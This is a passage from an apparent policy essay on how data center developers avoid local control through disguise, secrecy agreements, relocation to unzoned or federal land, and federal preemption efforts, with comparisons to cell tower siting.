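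Parks argues that hiding towers keeps people uninformed about networks they pay for and use every day, since most people notice infrastructure only when it breaks or turns up in the wrong place. But she thinks the antenna tree "actually exposes more than it hides", because people laugh at it and start to wonder what it is.

She is probably right about steeples, where a family that moves in next door may never learn that there is an antenna inside. But disguise did much less to reduce residents' control, because a carrier still had to apply and make its case to the board, and the board itself often required the disguise.

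### What a facade can hide

Northern Virginia has the most experience regulating the appearance of data centers. Loudoun County has for years required developers to break up blank walls that face a road, with features such as windows, recesses or changes of material, and to screen rooftop and ground machinery. Fairfax County adopted stricter rules in September 2024, which also cover facade design but add minimum distances. The building must stand at least 200 feet from a residential property line, and ground equipment must be at least 500 feet away unless the building stands in between. The developer must submit a noise study before the county approves the site plan and another after the data center opens.

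Cities elsewhere have similar rules. Phoenix requires a landscaped strip 30 feet wide around the site, and Tempe, Arizona, keeps data centers 500 feet from homes, according to AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*. AI Now, a research group that campaigns for limits on data centers, calls Tempe's rule the strongest of its kind but wants a distance of at least half a mile.

These rules cost the developer little. A $200,000 disguise can double the price of a cell tower, while brick panels and a row of trees are a tiny share of the budget for a billion-dollar campus. They improve the view from the road, but they can't disguise a million-square-foot building as something else. A large campus also needs a substation and high-voltage lines, which a hedge can't hide.

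Appearance matters to some opponents. In *Live Free or Ban Data Centers*, Britschgi reported that residents of southeastern Ohio, where many rural counties have no zoning, complained about large, unsightly buildings on farmland. They also complained that officials and builders told them too little. Good landscaping would at least partly answer the first complaint.

Camouflage would do nothing about electricity bills. A data center draws the same power behind a row of oaks as in an open field, and if its demand raises rates, it raises them for customers 50 miles away who have never seen it. The same is true of water when the data center draws on a shared supply. AI Now points out that moving data centers into industrial zones doesn't change how much power and water they use either.

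Building rules can do more about noise than about any other objection, but the useful ones cover machinery and distance rather than appearance. Starting in 2022, people in Great Oak, a subdivision near Manassas, Virginia, complained of a constant hum from the cooling equipment at Amazon's data centers next door. Amazon responded by modifying the fans.

Distance helps more. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a fan from Tempe's 500 feet to AI Now's half mile would cut its noise by about 14 decibels, making it seem less than half as loud to most people. Noise from long rows of fans fades more slowly, so the reduction would be smaller. In crowded northern Virginia, few sites are at least half a mile from a house. The state's legislative auditor, JLARC, found in 2024 that about a third of Virginia's data centers were near residential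 areas.

Britschgi, who writes for Reason, thinks these objections are overblown. He argues that data centers are fairly quiet, give off no noxious fumes, use a normal amount of water and put little strain on roads or schools. If he is right, appearance is a larger share of the real harm and screening should satisfy more people. His description fits an ordinary data center on the public grid much better than it fits a campus with its own gas power plant, like the one Oracle first planned in New Mexico. Even if the harms are small, voters in 2026 were not voting on how the buildings looked, and ugliness was not among the complaints that Data Center Watch recorded most often.

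Facade rules leave the public about as well informed as before, since anyone can see that a large building has gone up and can usually find out what it is. Their effect on public control is mixed. Elected officials adopt the rules in open meetings, and neighbors get some benefit from them. But a requirement to vary the wall every so many feet is an objective standard that a staff planner can check without a hearing. A county can therefore have detailed design rules and still approve every data center by right, as Loudoun did until 2025.

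### Code names, shell companies and silent officials

Concealment starts well before the building is designed. A consultant or a developer's agent typically calls the county's economic development office about an unnamed client, using a code name such as "Project Mila", which Trenton residents came to know. The caller asks how much power and water are available and what tax breaks the county might offer. Before sharing details, the caller asks officials to sign a *nondisclosure agreement*, promising not to reveal what they learn. Meanwhile a *shell company*, a newly formed business with no visible link to its owner, buys options on the land. Meta's Louisiana campus went through state proceedings under the name of a subsidiary, Laidley LLC.

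When the project needs a rezoning or a permit, the public notice names the shell company. By then some officials may have known about the project for a year.

These agreements are common. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby reported in the Virginia Mercury in April 2025 that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed one, according to AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*. Later that year, NBC News looked at more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that officials had signed agreements in most of them. Neither count shows how much each agreement covered. An agreement might protect only a company's engineering drawings, or it might keep a council member from telling voters who wants to build.

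A nondisclosure agreement can't cancel a state's public records law by itself, but it often doesn't need to, because many of those laws already exempt business information that a company hands over in confidence. Virginia's law exempts certain proprietary records that a company gives a public body for business development under a promise of confidentiality, which the agreement supplies.

The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River, shows how long the secrecy can last. Google negotiated its first data center there in 2005 through a company called Design LLC, and local officials signed confidentiality agreements. Residents soon knew that the data center belonged to Google, but they didn't know how much water it used.

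In 2021 Google wanted to build two more data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, and negotiated a $28.5 million deal with the city to expand the city's water system. The Oregonian asked the city for records of Google's water use. The city refused, claiming the figures were a trade secret, and when the county's district attorney ordered it to release them, it sued the newspaper. Google paid the city's legal costs. The council approved the water deal in November 2021, while the lawsuit was pending. The city settled in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google's data centers had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water the city used.

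The council had full power over the deal, and its members could have asked for the numbers themselves. Residents could speak at the meeting, but without knowing the most important fact about the proposal. The Dalles therefore resembles the second imaginary town near the start of this history, which had plenty of formal control but too little information to use it well. Disguised cell towers never put residents in that position. They might dislike the imitation pine, but anyone could look up its height and location in the application.

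Secrecy does the most damage where existing zoning allows a project by right. A rezoning requires public notice and a hearing, even if the name on them is unfamiliar. If no rezoning is needed, neighbors may learn what the building is only when the walls go up, too late to ask the council to change the zoning.

### Why developers want the secrecy

Land prices are the oldest reason for developers to hide their identity. In the mid-1960s Walt Disney's company used shell companies to buy about 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, for an average of under $200 an acre. After a local newspaper identified the buyer in October 1965, asking prices nearby rose to many times that. A developer assembling a data center campus from a dozen farms has the same worry, because the last farmer to sell can hold out for a much higher price once everyone knows that a large technology company needs the land. This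 is a good reason for secrecy until the developer has the land under contract. After that, a county could reasonably require the company's name before holding a hearing.

The second reason is competition. A rival who learns where a company plans to build, and how much power it has requested, can estimate how many AI chips it will have and when. The rival might also try to secure power from the same substation first. Counties and states compete too, and an official courting a project may not want the next county to hear of it. These concerns last longer than the concern about land prices, but they weaken once construction starts and satellite images begin to reveal a campus's capacity. Google argued that its water use in The Dalles was a competitive secret, but it now publishes water figures for its individual data centers every year, apparently without much harm to its business.

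Developers also cite security as a reason for secrecy. In 2021 federal agents arrested Seth Pendley, a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in northern Virginia, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The risk of such attacks is a strong reason to withhold floor plans, guard schedules and fiber cable routes. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the company's name, because Pendley already knew whose building he wanted to attack, and it is hardly a reason to withhold a site's monthly water use.

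AI Now notes that developers sometimes apply for permits before they have found a tenant. In those cases, a disclosure rule can't reveal the tenant's name. AI Now advises cities to reject any application if the developer can't account for the project's expected use of resources, with or without a tenant. That seems fair, since a developer that asks a utility for 300 megawatts knows how much power it wants.

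### Rules that force disclosure

Local governments have moved faster than most states to limit secrecy. The township board in Big Rapids, Michigan, barred its employees and elected officials from signing nondisclosure agreements on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. Pima County, Arizona, allows the agreements, but they expire 90 days before any vote, and the county must then disclose everything. Tucson, which is in Pima County and had its own fight over a proposal code-named Project Blue, requires all documents on a data center project to be public 90 days before any public meeting.

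The 90-day approach looks like the better design. A developer can keep its name quiet while it buys land, when secrecy is easiest to justify, and residents get three months with the facts before officials decide. A total ban like the one in Big Rapids is simpler to enforce, but it may drive a developer who needs early secrecy to the next county, where officials will agree to it.

If a project needs a rezoning, a council can insist on knowing which company is behind it without passing a new rule. In Mooresville, North Carolina, the developer Tract proposed a $30 billion data center project that needed a rezoning, and the commissioners refused to support it without knowing the company's name. Tract withdrew in August 2025. A planner reviewing a by-right application couldn't have insisted on the name.

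States have been more hesitant. Bernard found that limits on nondisclosure agreements were among the new concerns in bills over the year to August 2026. Twelve of the 47 measures he counted as enacted or adopted called for data collection, a study or a report. In 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest data centers to study the noise at nearby homes and schools, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one that would have required data centers to report their water use. Texas passed a law that year requiring very large power users to tell their utility whether they have asked for the same power elsewhere. The law helps grid planners avoid counting the same project twice, but it doesn't require companies to disclose anything to neighbors.

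Ordinary notice law has sometimes done more than any of these. Prince William County rezoned about 1,700 acres of homes and farms near the Manassas battlefield for 37 data centers. Residents sued, and a judge overturned the rezoning because the county had not made available the plans and proposed ordinances mentioned in its public notices. Westlake lost its tower case over a similar lapse, which helped the company rather than the residents.

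Disclosure rules also need penalties large enough to matter to the companies they cover. Benton County, Arkansas, fines a developer $1,000 for violating its data center ordinance, which is 0.0001% of the cost of a billion-dollar project. AI Now recommends that local governments be able to revoke the permit instead. It also recommends that they require monthly reports on water and electricity use after the data center opens, because the figures in an application are only forecasts.

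Even strict disclosure rules usually don't cover the customers of the company that runs the building. Amazon's cloud business, for example, rents computing to thousands of customers, including Palantir, which supplies software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A town could know the landowner, developer, operator, lender and monthly water use, and still not know what the computers are doing. AI Now recommends regulating harmful uses of AI directly, since a zoning board has no practical way to monitor them. Some residents oppose a data center because of what it is used for, and they can't fully learn that from disclosures about the site.

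## Relocation: refused projects and land beyond local control

A company can disguise a tower or keep its name off an application to build on the site it first chose, or it can move to another site. Cell carriers often moved, but rarely far. Data center developers can move to another county or state, and some have found land where local government has little or no say.

### How far a tower could move

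Many towns tried to move towers by writing minimum distances into their zoning. In the late 1990s Boca Raton, Florida, required towers to stand at least 500 feet from homes. A tower that far from every house needs a circle of land 1,000 feet across, or about 18 acres, with no homes on it. Few lots in a built-up suburb are that big, so a rule like this mostly leaves carriers with golf courses, large parks, school grounds, shopping centers and industrial land.

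A carrier could use one of those sites only if the signal still reached its customers. In Westlake, the tower company's expert measured a coverage gap of about 3.5 square miles. If the gap were a circle, its radius would be a little over a mile. If the antennas could reach a mile and a half, which is plausible in a flat suburb, the carrier could move the tower about 2,300 feet from the center in any direction and still cover the whole gap. It would therefore need a willing landowner and a lawful site within a circle of about 400 acres.

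Hills and trees shrink that circle. A taller tower widens it, so a strict setback can leave neighbors with a tower that is farther away but easier to see. If the circle contains no lawful site, the carrier can argue that the setback amounts to an effective prohibition. Under the least intrusive means test, it can use its list of rejected sites as evidence.

Towns also steered antennas onto existing structures. Many codes required a carrier to show that no nearby tower, rooftop or water tank would work before proposing a new tower. Sharing reduces the number of towers but concentrates equipment near the people who already live beside one. Under the Spectrum Act, a town that accepts a tower also accepts a good deal of later equipment.

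Schools, fire stations, parks and churches became common sites for cell towers because they are often the only large or tall properties in a residential area. A church decides for itself whether to lease space to a carrier, though the carrier still needs any permit the zoning requires. On public land, the town can decline to sign a lease.

These rules could have pushed towers toward poorer households, because industrial and commercial districts often border cheaper housing, where people have less money for lawyers and radio engineers. But carriers also built early where customers could afford mobile phones, which in the 1990s meant affluent suburbs and busy highways. Some of the hardest fights took place in rich towns like Medina. A map of today's towers and household incomes would not separate these two effects. A fairer test would compare, for each application, the neighbors of the site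 the carrier first wanted with the neighbors of the site where it built.

When a tower moved within a town, different residents had to look at it, but they usually got the same notice and hearing as the old neighbors. Both groups elected the council that made the decision.

### Antennas on federal property

The 1996 Act also gave carriers a way to avoid the zoning board. Section 704(c) gave the president 180 days to set up procedures by which federal agencies "may make available" their property for new telecommunications services on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. According to Ruane, President Clinton had already ordered in August 1995 that the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's real estate, start on this. The agency published its procedures on March 29, 1996, seven weeks after the Act became law.

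Because the law used the word "may," each agency was free to refuse. In 2012 Congress required a standard application form and master contracts for antennas on federal buildings and land, but the agency that controls a property still decides whether to let a carrier use it.

In 2001, a carrier built a tower about 100 feet tall near Old Faithful in Yellowstone National Park, visible from the historic district around the geyser. Park officials had issued the permit, so preservation groups had no county board to appeal to and complained to the park instead. In 2009, the park adopted a wireless plan that called for moving the tower to a less visible spot. Objectors had some influence, but only after the tower was built and at the discretion of park managers.

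Most carriers had little use for federal land because a tower in a national forest can't serve a suburb well. Data centers, however, can serve users from far away.

### Project Blue after Tucson said no

In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted three to two to sell 290 acres of county desert southeast of Tucson to Beale Infrastructure, which was planning a data center campus code-named Project Blue. Beale then wanted Tucson to annex the land, mainly so the city's water utility could supply treated wastewater for cooling. After crowded and angry meetings, the city council voted unanimously against the project that August.

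Beale kept the same site, which remained in unincorporated Pima County without annexation. The county supervisors had already approved the sale and the zoning. Beale redesigned the cooling system to need far less water. Tucson Electric Power, a private utility that serves customers inside and outside the city, agreed to supply the electricity, and state regulators approved the contract in December 2025.

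A year later the campus is under construction. Beale expects to complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The company that owns the project's wells has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, or about 31 million gallons.

The council's vote changed the project's water supply. The original design would have used roughly 1,900 acre-feet a year, about twenty times what the wells may pump. If the wells turn out to be the only supply, Tucson's refusal saved a lot of water. But the city lost the chance to write conditions into an annexation agreement, the wells draw on groundwater instead of treated wastewater, and cooling with less water usually takes more electricity. The city could withhold its own water, but it had no power over the land or the electricity, and those parts of the project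 went ahead.

People in Tucson can still follow the project through state well permits, regulators' filings and aerial photographs. They also keep some influence because they vote for the county supervisors, though they share that vote with the rest of the county and the key decisions have been made. Some residents have found smaller ways to object. In July 2026, a recycling and green waste business stopped providing water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).

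The county also changed its secrecy rules after Project Blue, but a legal analysis reportedly concluded that it couldn't amend agreements it had already signed. One of those agreements covered a data center proposal that the public had never heard of (Ferguson, 2026, *Another secret data center*). The proposal, code-named Project Gravel, would occupy 160 acres west of the town of Sahuarita, according to records the Tucson Agenda requested from the county. County staff had been evaluating it for months (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*). That site, too, is outside any city limits.

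Kunichoff writes that the debate moved in 2026 from Tucson to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County, the next county to the east. *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (Migoya, 2026) reports that Musk is behind a proposed $50 billion AI campus near the small town of Willcox in Cochise, with a hearing due on December 9. There is no sign that Tucson's refusal sent Musk there, and cheap open land would attract a campus of that size anyway. But residents of each new place have to learn about water rights, utility contracts and nondisclosure agreements from the beginning, often after their own officials have been discussing the project for months.

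### Who decided in Box Elder County

Much of Box Elder County, in the northwestern corner of Utah, is empty. In the spring of 2026, O'Leary Digital, led by Paul Palandjian and the television investor Kevin O'Leary, proposed a 40,000-acre data center complex called Stratos in the county's Hansel Valley. The Regulatory Review reported that in May the three county commissioners voted unanimously to advance the project over local protests, citing the economy and national security. The project could eventually have up to 9,000 megawatts of its own generating capacity, about eleven times San Diego's average power use.

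According to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*, the county had no rules for data centers and had never zoned large parts of its unincorporated land. Commissioner Lee Perry says this left the commissioners with limited ability to block the project, even though the county held a vote.

The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes economic development with a military element, is also backing Stratos. According to Carlisle (2026), in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center*, a MIDA employee emailed the county commissioners about the project on March 26, and the commissioners had two meetings about it before the public knew.

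Perry's account is probably right about the zoning, but it understates the commissioners' responsibility. O'Leary Digital and MIDA sought two resolutions from the county, and KSL reports that those resolutions allowed the plans to proceed. If the commissioners had voted no, the company might have tried to build on the unzoned land without MIDA's help, or MIDA might have looked for another route, but either would have been slower and riskier. The commissioners could at least have asked for something in return for their approval.

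The strongest bargaining came from state politicians, whom people across Utah elect, a month after the county had approved the project. On June 4, state Senate president Stuart Adams announced that O'Leary had agreed to his list of conditions (Daily Herald, *Changing the plan*, 2026), including a much smaller footprint (Sandor, *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint*, 2026). The first phase of power generation is now limited to 1,500 megawatts, and Palandjian says the updated plans also reflect comments from Governor Spencer Cox.

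Local voters petitioned for a public vote on the two resolutions in November, but the county halted the effort, and opponents have sued to reverse that decision. Their lawsuit is one of three pending over the project, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost the Republican primary in June, partly because of Stratos.

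The county has since changed its rules. It adopted a 180-day moratorium in June, and on December 2 the commissioners banned data centers in unincorporated areas if they need at least 10 megawatts or use at least 10 acre-feet of water a year. They also zoned the land that had never been zoned. None of this applies to Stratos, whose first phase alone would be 150 times the new limit.

Several bodies can still stop or shrink the project. It needs water rights from the state, and environmental groups have challenged its application. MIDA has to approve further steps, and a judge could rule for the opponents in one of the lawsuits. Palandjian says the completed project would use less than 900,000 gallons of water a day on average, or about 1,000 acre-feet a year, which is also the figure critics have used. He says the company will report its actual withdrawals every year under a new Utah law on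 data center water use. Residents will be able to check the project's water use, which people in The Dalles could not do for years, but they would have no vote on the project even if its use were high.

### Counties without zoning

Much of rural southeastern Ohio is in the position Box Elder County was in last spring. Britschgi recounts a report by the Ohio public broadcaster WOUB that a growing number of data centers are being developed in the region's unzoned counties, where local officials can do little to block them. Without zoning, officials have no use permit to refuse, and there is usually no hearing.

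Developers have other reasons to build in these counties, including cheap land and access to power lines. It isn't clear that any of the Ohio projects moved there because another place had refused them. But a developer that has lost a rezoning fight would find the lack of zoning attractive.

Residents can close the gap by adopting zoning, which Ohio law generally requires rural counties and townships to put to a local vote. Many people don't want zoning. One woman told the broadcaster she liked not having to ask permission to put up a fence but also wanted some protection from data centers. Britschgi, who dislikes zoning, thinks these wishes are hard to reconcile because a code that can stop a data center can also stop nearly anything else. He points to Caroline, New York, where a temporary moratorium meant to stop a Dollar General store grew into a campaign to zone the whole town.

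A county might be able to regulate only facilities that use more than a certain amount of power, as Box Elder did with its 10-megawatt limit, and leave fences alone. Whether it may do that without a full zoning code depends on state law. If more places follow Adams County, Ohio, where voters approved zoning in November, only developers who arrive early will be able to avoid local control by building on unzoned land.

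Until then, the county can tell people little about what is coming. In a zoned city, even a by-right project needs a zoning certificate, which a reporter can request. In an unzoned county, the first public record may be a deed, a building permit or an application to a state agency for an air permit. These state agencies have power over a campus that wants to run its own gas turbines, so opponents will often find them more useful than the county commissioners.

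### What the government has offered on its own land

The federal government owns a great deal of land, and President Trump has tried to attract data centers to it. On July 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, chip factories and other facilities that support them.

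The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes an executive order that directs the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives, and directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews by using existing exemptions and creating new ones. The order also revokes a Biden order that had attached climate and diversity requirements to AI data centers on federal land.

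The order offers developers federal land, where local zoning has much less force, and leaves zoning on private land in place. Federal agencies generally don't need a town's approval to build on federal property. The law is less settled for private companies that lease the land. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to exempt a private mine in a national forest from California's permit requirement, but it assumed that the state could not dictate how the land was used. A city would therefore struggle to use zoning to keep a leased data center off a base, but state rules on air pollution or water might still apply to the company.

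The Energy Department moved first by asking companies for ideas in April 2025, and it made a parallel announcement with the July order, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have long histories of nuclear work, large areas closed to the public and high-capacity power lines. Many people nearby also depend on the sites for jobs, so a new federal project there may meet less resistance than it would in a suburb.

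The Interior Department followed in September 2026, telling Bureau of Land Management officials to identify public land for AI data centers, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026), an article in a newsletter that campaigns against such uses. The article also cites an Economist/YouGov poll from late August in which 51% of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 20% said they were good.

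In November the Army asked for proposals for commercial development at nine installations, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Army Opens Military Bases to Commercial AI Data Centers*. At Naval Air Station Lemoore in California, the energy company Ameresco is leasing military land for an AI data center it is developing with CyrusOne. The companies expect the first phase to open by 2027, and CyrusOne says the center will serve federal customers, according to EnergyTech's *Ameresco, CyrusOne Building AI Data Center, Microgrid at California Master Jet Base*. A commercial data center on land that a city expected to use for housing is harder to defend than a data center for the military on a military base, which is a fairly ordinary federal project.

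### The Navy campus in San Diego

The Navy has wanted to rebuild the San Diego campus of its information warfare command, NAVWAR, since 2021. The site covers more than 70 acres near the city's Old Town. Under the plan, a private developer would build new offices and laboratories for the Navy and pay for them by developing the rest of the land. In 2024 the Navy described the private development as housing, shops, commercial space and possibly a transit center.

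In October 2026, public records revealed that the development firm of San Diego businessman Doug Manchester had been talking to local energy utilities about a different idea for the site, a 400-megawatt data center (Elmer 2026, *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site*). Four hundred megawatts is about half the city's average electricity use. Navy officials and the developers say they have made no final decision (Nieberg 2026, *As Navy takes heat over San Diego data center pitch*).

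The city council responded on October 27 by unanimously passing a 45-day emergency pause on data centers. The council can renew it over the next 20 months while it writes permanent rules, according to Sitton (2026), in *City council unanimously pauses data center construction*. The pause has little effect on the project that prompted it. Even a permanent ban would leave City Hall "near powerless" over the Navy's land, Elmer (2026) reported in *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site*.

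Roswell has held off one tower for sixteen years. San Diego's council has unanimously objected to a much bigger project, but its objection carries almost no legal weight because of who owns the land.

San Diego residents still have several ways to influence the project. The Navy has to finish an environmental impact statement and issue a formal decision before work can begin, which normally lets the public read the plans and comment. If the Navy narrows that review under the 2025 order, residents will lose their best source of official information. The data center would also need a lot of electricity, so the utility and state regulators will have some say over how and when it connects to the grid.

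Congress can refuse the project outright. On October 29 four Democratic House members from the San Diego area said they would introduce a bill to block the data center unless local government is consulted and approves, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Scott Peters, Mike Levin, Juan Vargas Announce Bill* (2026). The bill would give a city a veto over federal land, whereas in 1996 Congress limited towns' power to refuse cell towers. Levin complained that local officials "did not have a seat at the table" when the project was chosen. Peters mostly wants homes on the site and has suggested reserving some for military families.

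### A bill that covers the wrong land

Another bill, H.R. 11002, would go further in one way. It would prohibit building data centers on land that the Forest Service or the Interior Department manages, with no exception for small projects and no waivers. Any such land that the government later sold or traded away would return to public ownership if anyone used it for a data center without Congress's approval. Otherwise, selling the land first would be an easy way around the ban. Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the bill on November 11 with 13 cosponsors.

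The bill would cover nearly all federal land by acreage, since the Forest Service and Interior's agencies manage roughly 95% of it. But it leaves out property that other agencies hold, as DataCenterFeed's *Dexter Bill Would Ban Data Center Construction* (2026) points out. The Energy Department's four sites, the Army's nine bases, Lemoore and the Navy campus in San Diego would all remain open to developers. The bill would stop the Interior Department's early-stage search for sites but would not affect any project described above that already has a location.

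That may be a sensible place to start, because it protects the land that the most people use and care about. It would also push developers who want federal land toward military and nuclear sites, where the public has the least access and officials have the strongest grounds for secrecy. As of mid-November, no committee had acted on the bill, and it will expire with this Congress in early January.

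### Abroad and in orbit

Singapore is the clearest case of a data center pause sending construction across a border. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centers because of their demands on land and electricity, and it did not resume until 2022. Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which went from very little data center capacity in 2021 to several hundred megawatts in operation within a few years. Companies in Singapore still had fast access to the computers, but the demand for power and water moved to Johor. Johor's government then began rejecting some applications as well.

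American companies build abroad for many reasons, including customers, cheap energy and invitations from foreign governments. Local opposition at home is probably a minor reason so far. The largest projects, such as the 1,000-megawatt campus that OpenAI and its partners announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025, need Washington's permission because the United States controls exports of the chips they use. Americans can see such a site in satellite images, as they can one in Indiana, but they have no hearing to attend, and the people who live near it may have no vote on it either.

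Very little computing has gone into orbit. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that draws about 700 watts. A rack in a new data center on the ground uses well over a hundred times as much power. SpaceX has proposed launching up to a million satellites for computing, but it only asked the FCC for permission in January 2026.

A data center in orbit would have no neighbors, use no local water and need no zoning approval. Amateur astronomers could track it but could not tell what it was computing. The FCC would have to license its radio signals and would take written comments from the public, as it does on its rules for cell towers.

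## Federal preemption: what a law for data centers would have to do

A developer who can't hide a project or move it can still try to persuade a higher level of government to overrule the town. Wireless carriers got Congress to partly overrule local governments in 1996. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or executive order overrides local zoning of data centers on private land, and no bill in Congress appears to propose doing so. People often assume otherwise because the federal government has spent two years on a separate effort to preempt state laws that regulate AI itself.

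### AI laws and zoning laws

The House version of the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws on AI models and AI systems for ten years. Critics thought it would also block local zoning. The bill defined an AI system broadly enough to include hardware, which arguably describes a data center. It also exempted laws that streamlined zoning to help AI spread, which could imply that it would block zoning laws that got in the way. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, warned that it would help companies put data centers near homes. Blaze Media's *Big Tech colonization is real*, an opinion column defending county boards, calls the provision an attempt to block "all zoning and regulation of AI facilities".

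The column probably overstates the case. The bill also exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and a limit on noise or building height applies to a warehouse as much as to a data center. An ordinance that named AI data centers and banned them would have been much more vulnerable to preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the provision, so no court had to settle the question.

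In December 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The order exempted data center laws from that proposal, according to The Regulatory Review, but the exemption doesn't cover "generally applicable permitting reforms". The administration could therefore still propose general permitting changes that also help data centers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that another part of the order tells agencies to look for funds to withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", with no exemption for data centers. Treating a zoning rule as an AI law would be a stretch, though, and withholding a state's money doesn't cancel a town's ordinance.

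Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register, concerns federal permits and federal land. When New York froze large data centers a year later, Trump demanded that the state end the freeze immediately, and Governor Hochul refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). In November, Overcash was still urging the administration to use the legal tools he believes it already has against state moratoria (Overcash, 2026, *How Trump can fight data center bans*, a Washington Examiner op-ed).

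Those tools are probably weaker than the op-ed's headline suggests. A president can override state or local law only with power from Congress or the Constitution, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because neither gave him that power. The Defense Production Act lets a president require suppliers to fill federal orders first, but it is very unclear whether that would override a zoning ban.

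So far the administration has helped data centers more by intervening in other kinds of disputes. In April 2026 the NAACP and other groups sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it was running dozens of gas turbines in Mississippi without a required Clean Air Act permit. The turbines power a $20 billion data center. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*, Associated Press). It argued that the economy and the military need the data center, and that enforcing federal law is ultimately the executive branch's job. In October it filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

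Mississippi decided that the plant needed no permit. If the Justice Department wins, the plant's neighbors will lose one of the few ways they have to challenge that decision, even though local zoning will not have changed.

### Bills that would help towns refuse

Several bills would make it easier for towns to turn data centers down. Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced H.R. 9262, the Local Control Protection Act, on June 11, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026), the bill would stop developers from suing a municipality or county in federal court over a refused application if officials based the refusal on documented findings about matters such as water, public health or community character. In 1996, by contrast, Congress let carriers challenge tower refusals in federal court.

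The bill would also bar federal agencies from approving a data center's permits while its developer is challenging a zoning denial in state or federal court. A developer whose campus needed a federal wetlands permit would have to choose between the permit and the lawsuit. This could be too harsh, because it would also penalize developers with a good case, such as one whose application a board denied in violation of its own code. Developers who wanted federal incentives would have to sign a public, enforceable agreement on community benefits.

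According to its sponsor's summary, the bill protects a local government that turns down an application. It probably wouldn't help Trenton, Ohio, where voters changed the city charter after the city had approved the project.

The Data Center Community Empowerment Act is milder. Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) announced its introduction in the House on November 18, with two Democratic and two Republican sponsors and a companion bill already in the Senate. The bill would give communities independent technical experts, supported by the Energy Department, to help them assess a project and negotiate with its developer. Liccardo, a California Democrat, said small towns that face the largest technology companies alone "get steamrolled". A council with its own engineer could question a forecast of water use and build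 a better record if it refused a project, though the bill wouldn't change who decides.

Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, wants data centers to be at least 2,500 feet from homes, which is close to the half mile that AI Now wants. The distance is one demand in his "Data Center Bill of Rights", H.Res. 1471, according to TechRadar's *A step too far?*. But a House resolution only states the chamber's opinion, so it would not bind counties even if it passed.

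*Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, September 2026) reports that the House has passed one data center bill by an overwhelming margin. The bill would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to pay for the electricity they use, but the regulators could reject the idea. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas has proposed reducing federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, which would help developers but not change zoning. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced.

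### Who expects Washington to step in

Christian Britschgi of Reason argued in September 2026 that states are unlikely to override local opposition to data centers as some have done for housing. Several states have made homes easier to build by limiting what local governments can refuse, because state lawmakers tend to care more about growth than town councils do. But Britschgi notes that governors who once courted data centers are now restricting them too. He sees more support in Washington, where officials worry about losing an AI race, and he cites the 1996 Act as precedent for a larger federal role. He dislikes zoning and thinks the public is in a "moral panic" over data centers, so his pessimism about the states presumably goes against his own preferences.

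de Boer draws the opposite lesson from housing and hopes that states will limit local discretion over data centers in the same way. Housing had a constituency that data centers lack. Renters and young families in every district could expect to benefit from more homes, while the benefits of an AI campus go mostly to people who will never connect their chatbot with a particular building.

Scott Segal, an energy lawyer, is more confident that the industry will prevail. "It's too important," he told Bloomberg Law in June, in a comment posted by his firm, Bracewell (2026). Bracewell lobbies for energy companies, which stand to sell a great deal of power to data centers. Segal predicted only that the country would build data centers, which could happen without a federal override if enough towns approve them. The same article cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for federal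 preemption.

### What happened when Congress chose the site

Even if Congress overrode local zoning, few data centers might get built as a result. In an article on process preemption, Ashira Ostrow argues that aggressive federal preemption falters because "local opposition, in contrast to local authority, cannot be preempted". If Congress took away a zoning board's vote, residents could still sue, lobby their governor, vote out officials and oppose every other permit the project needs.

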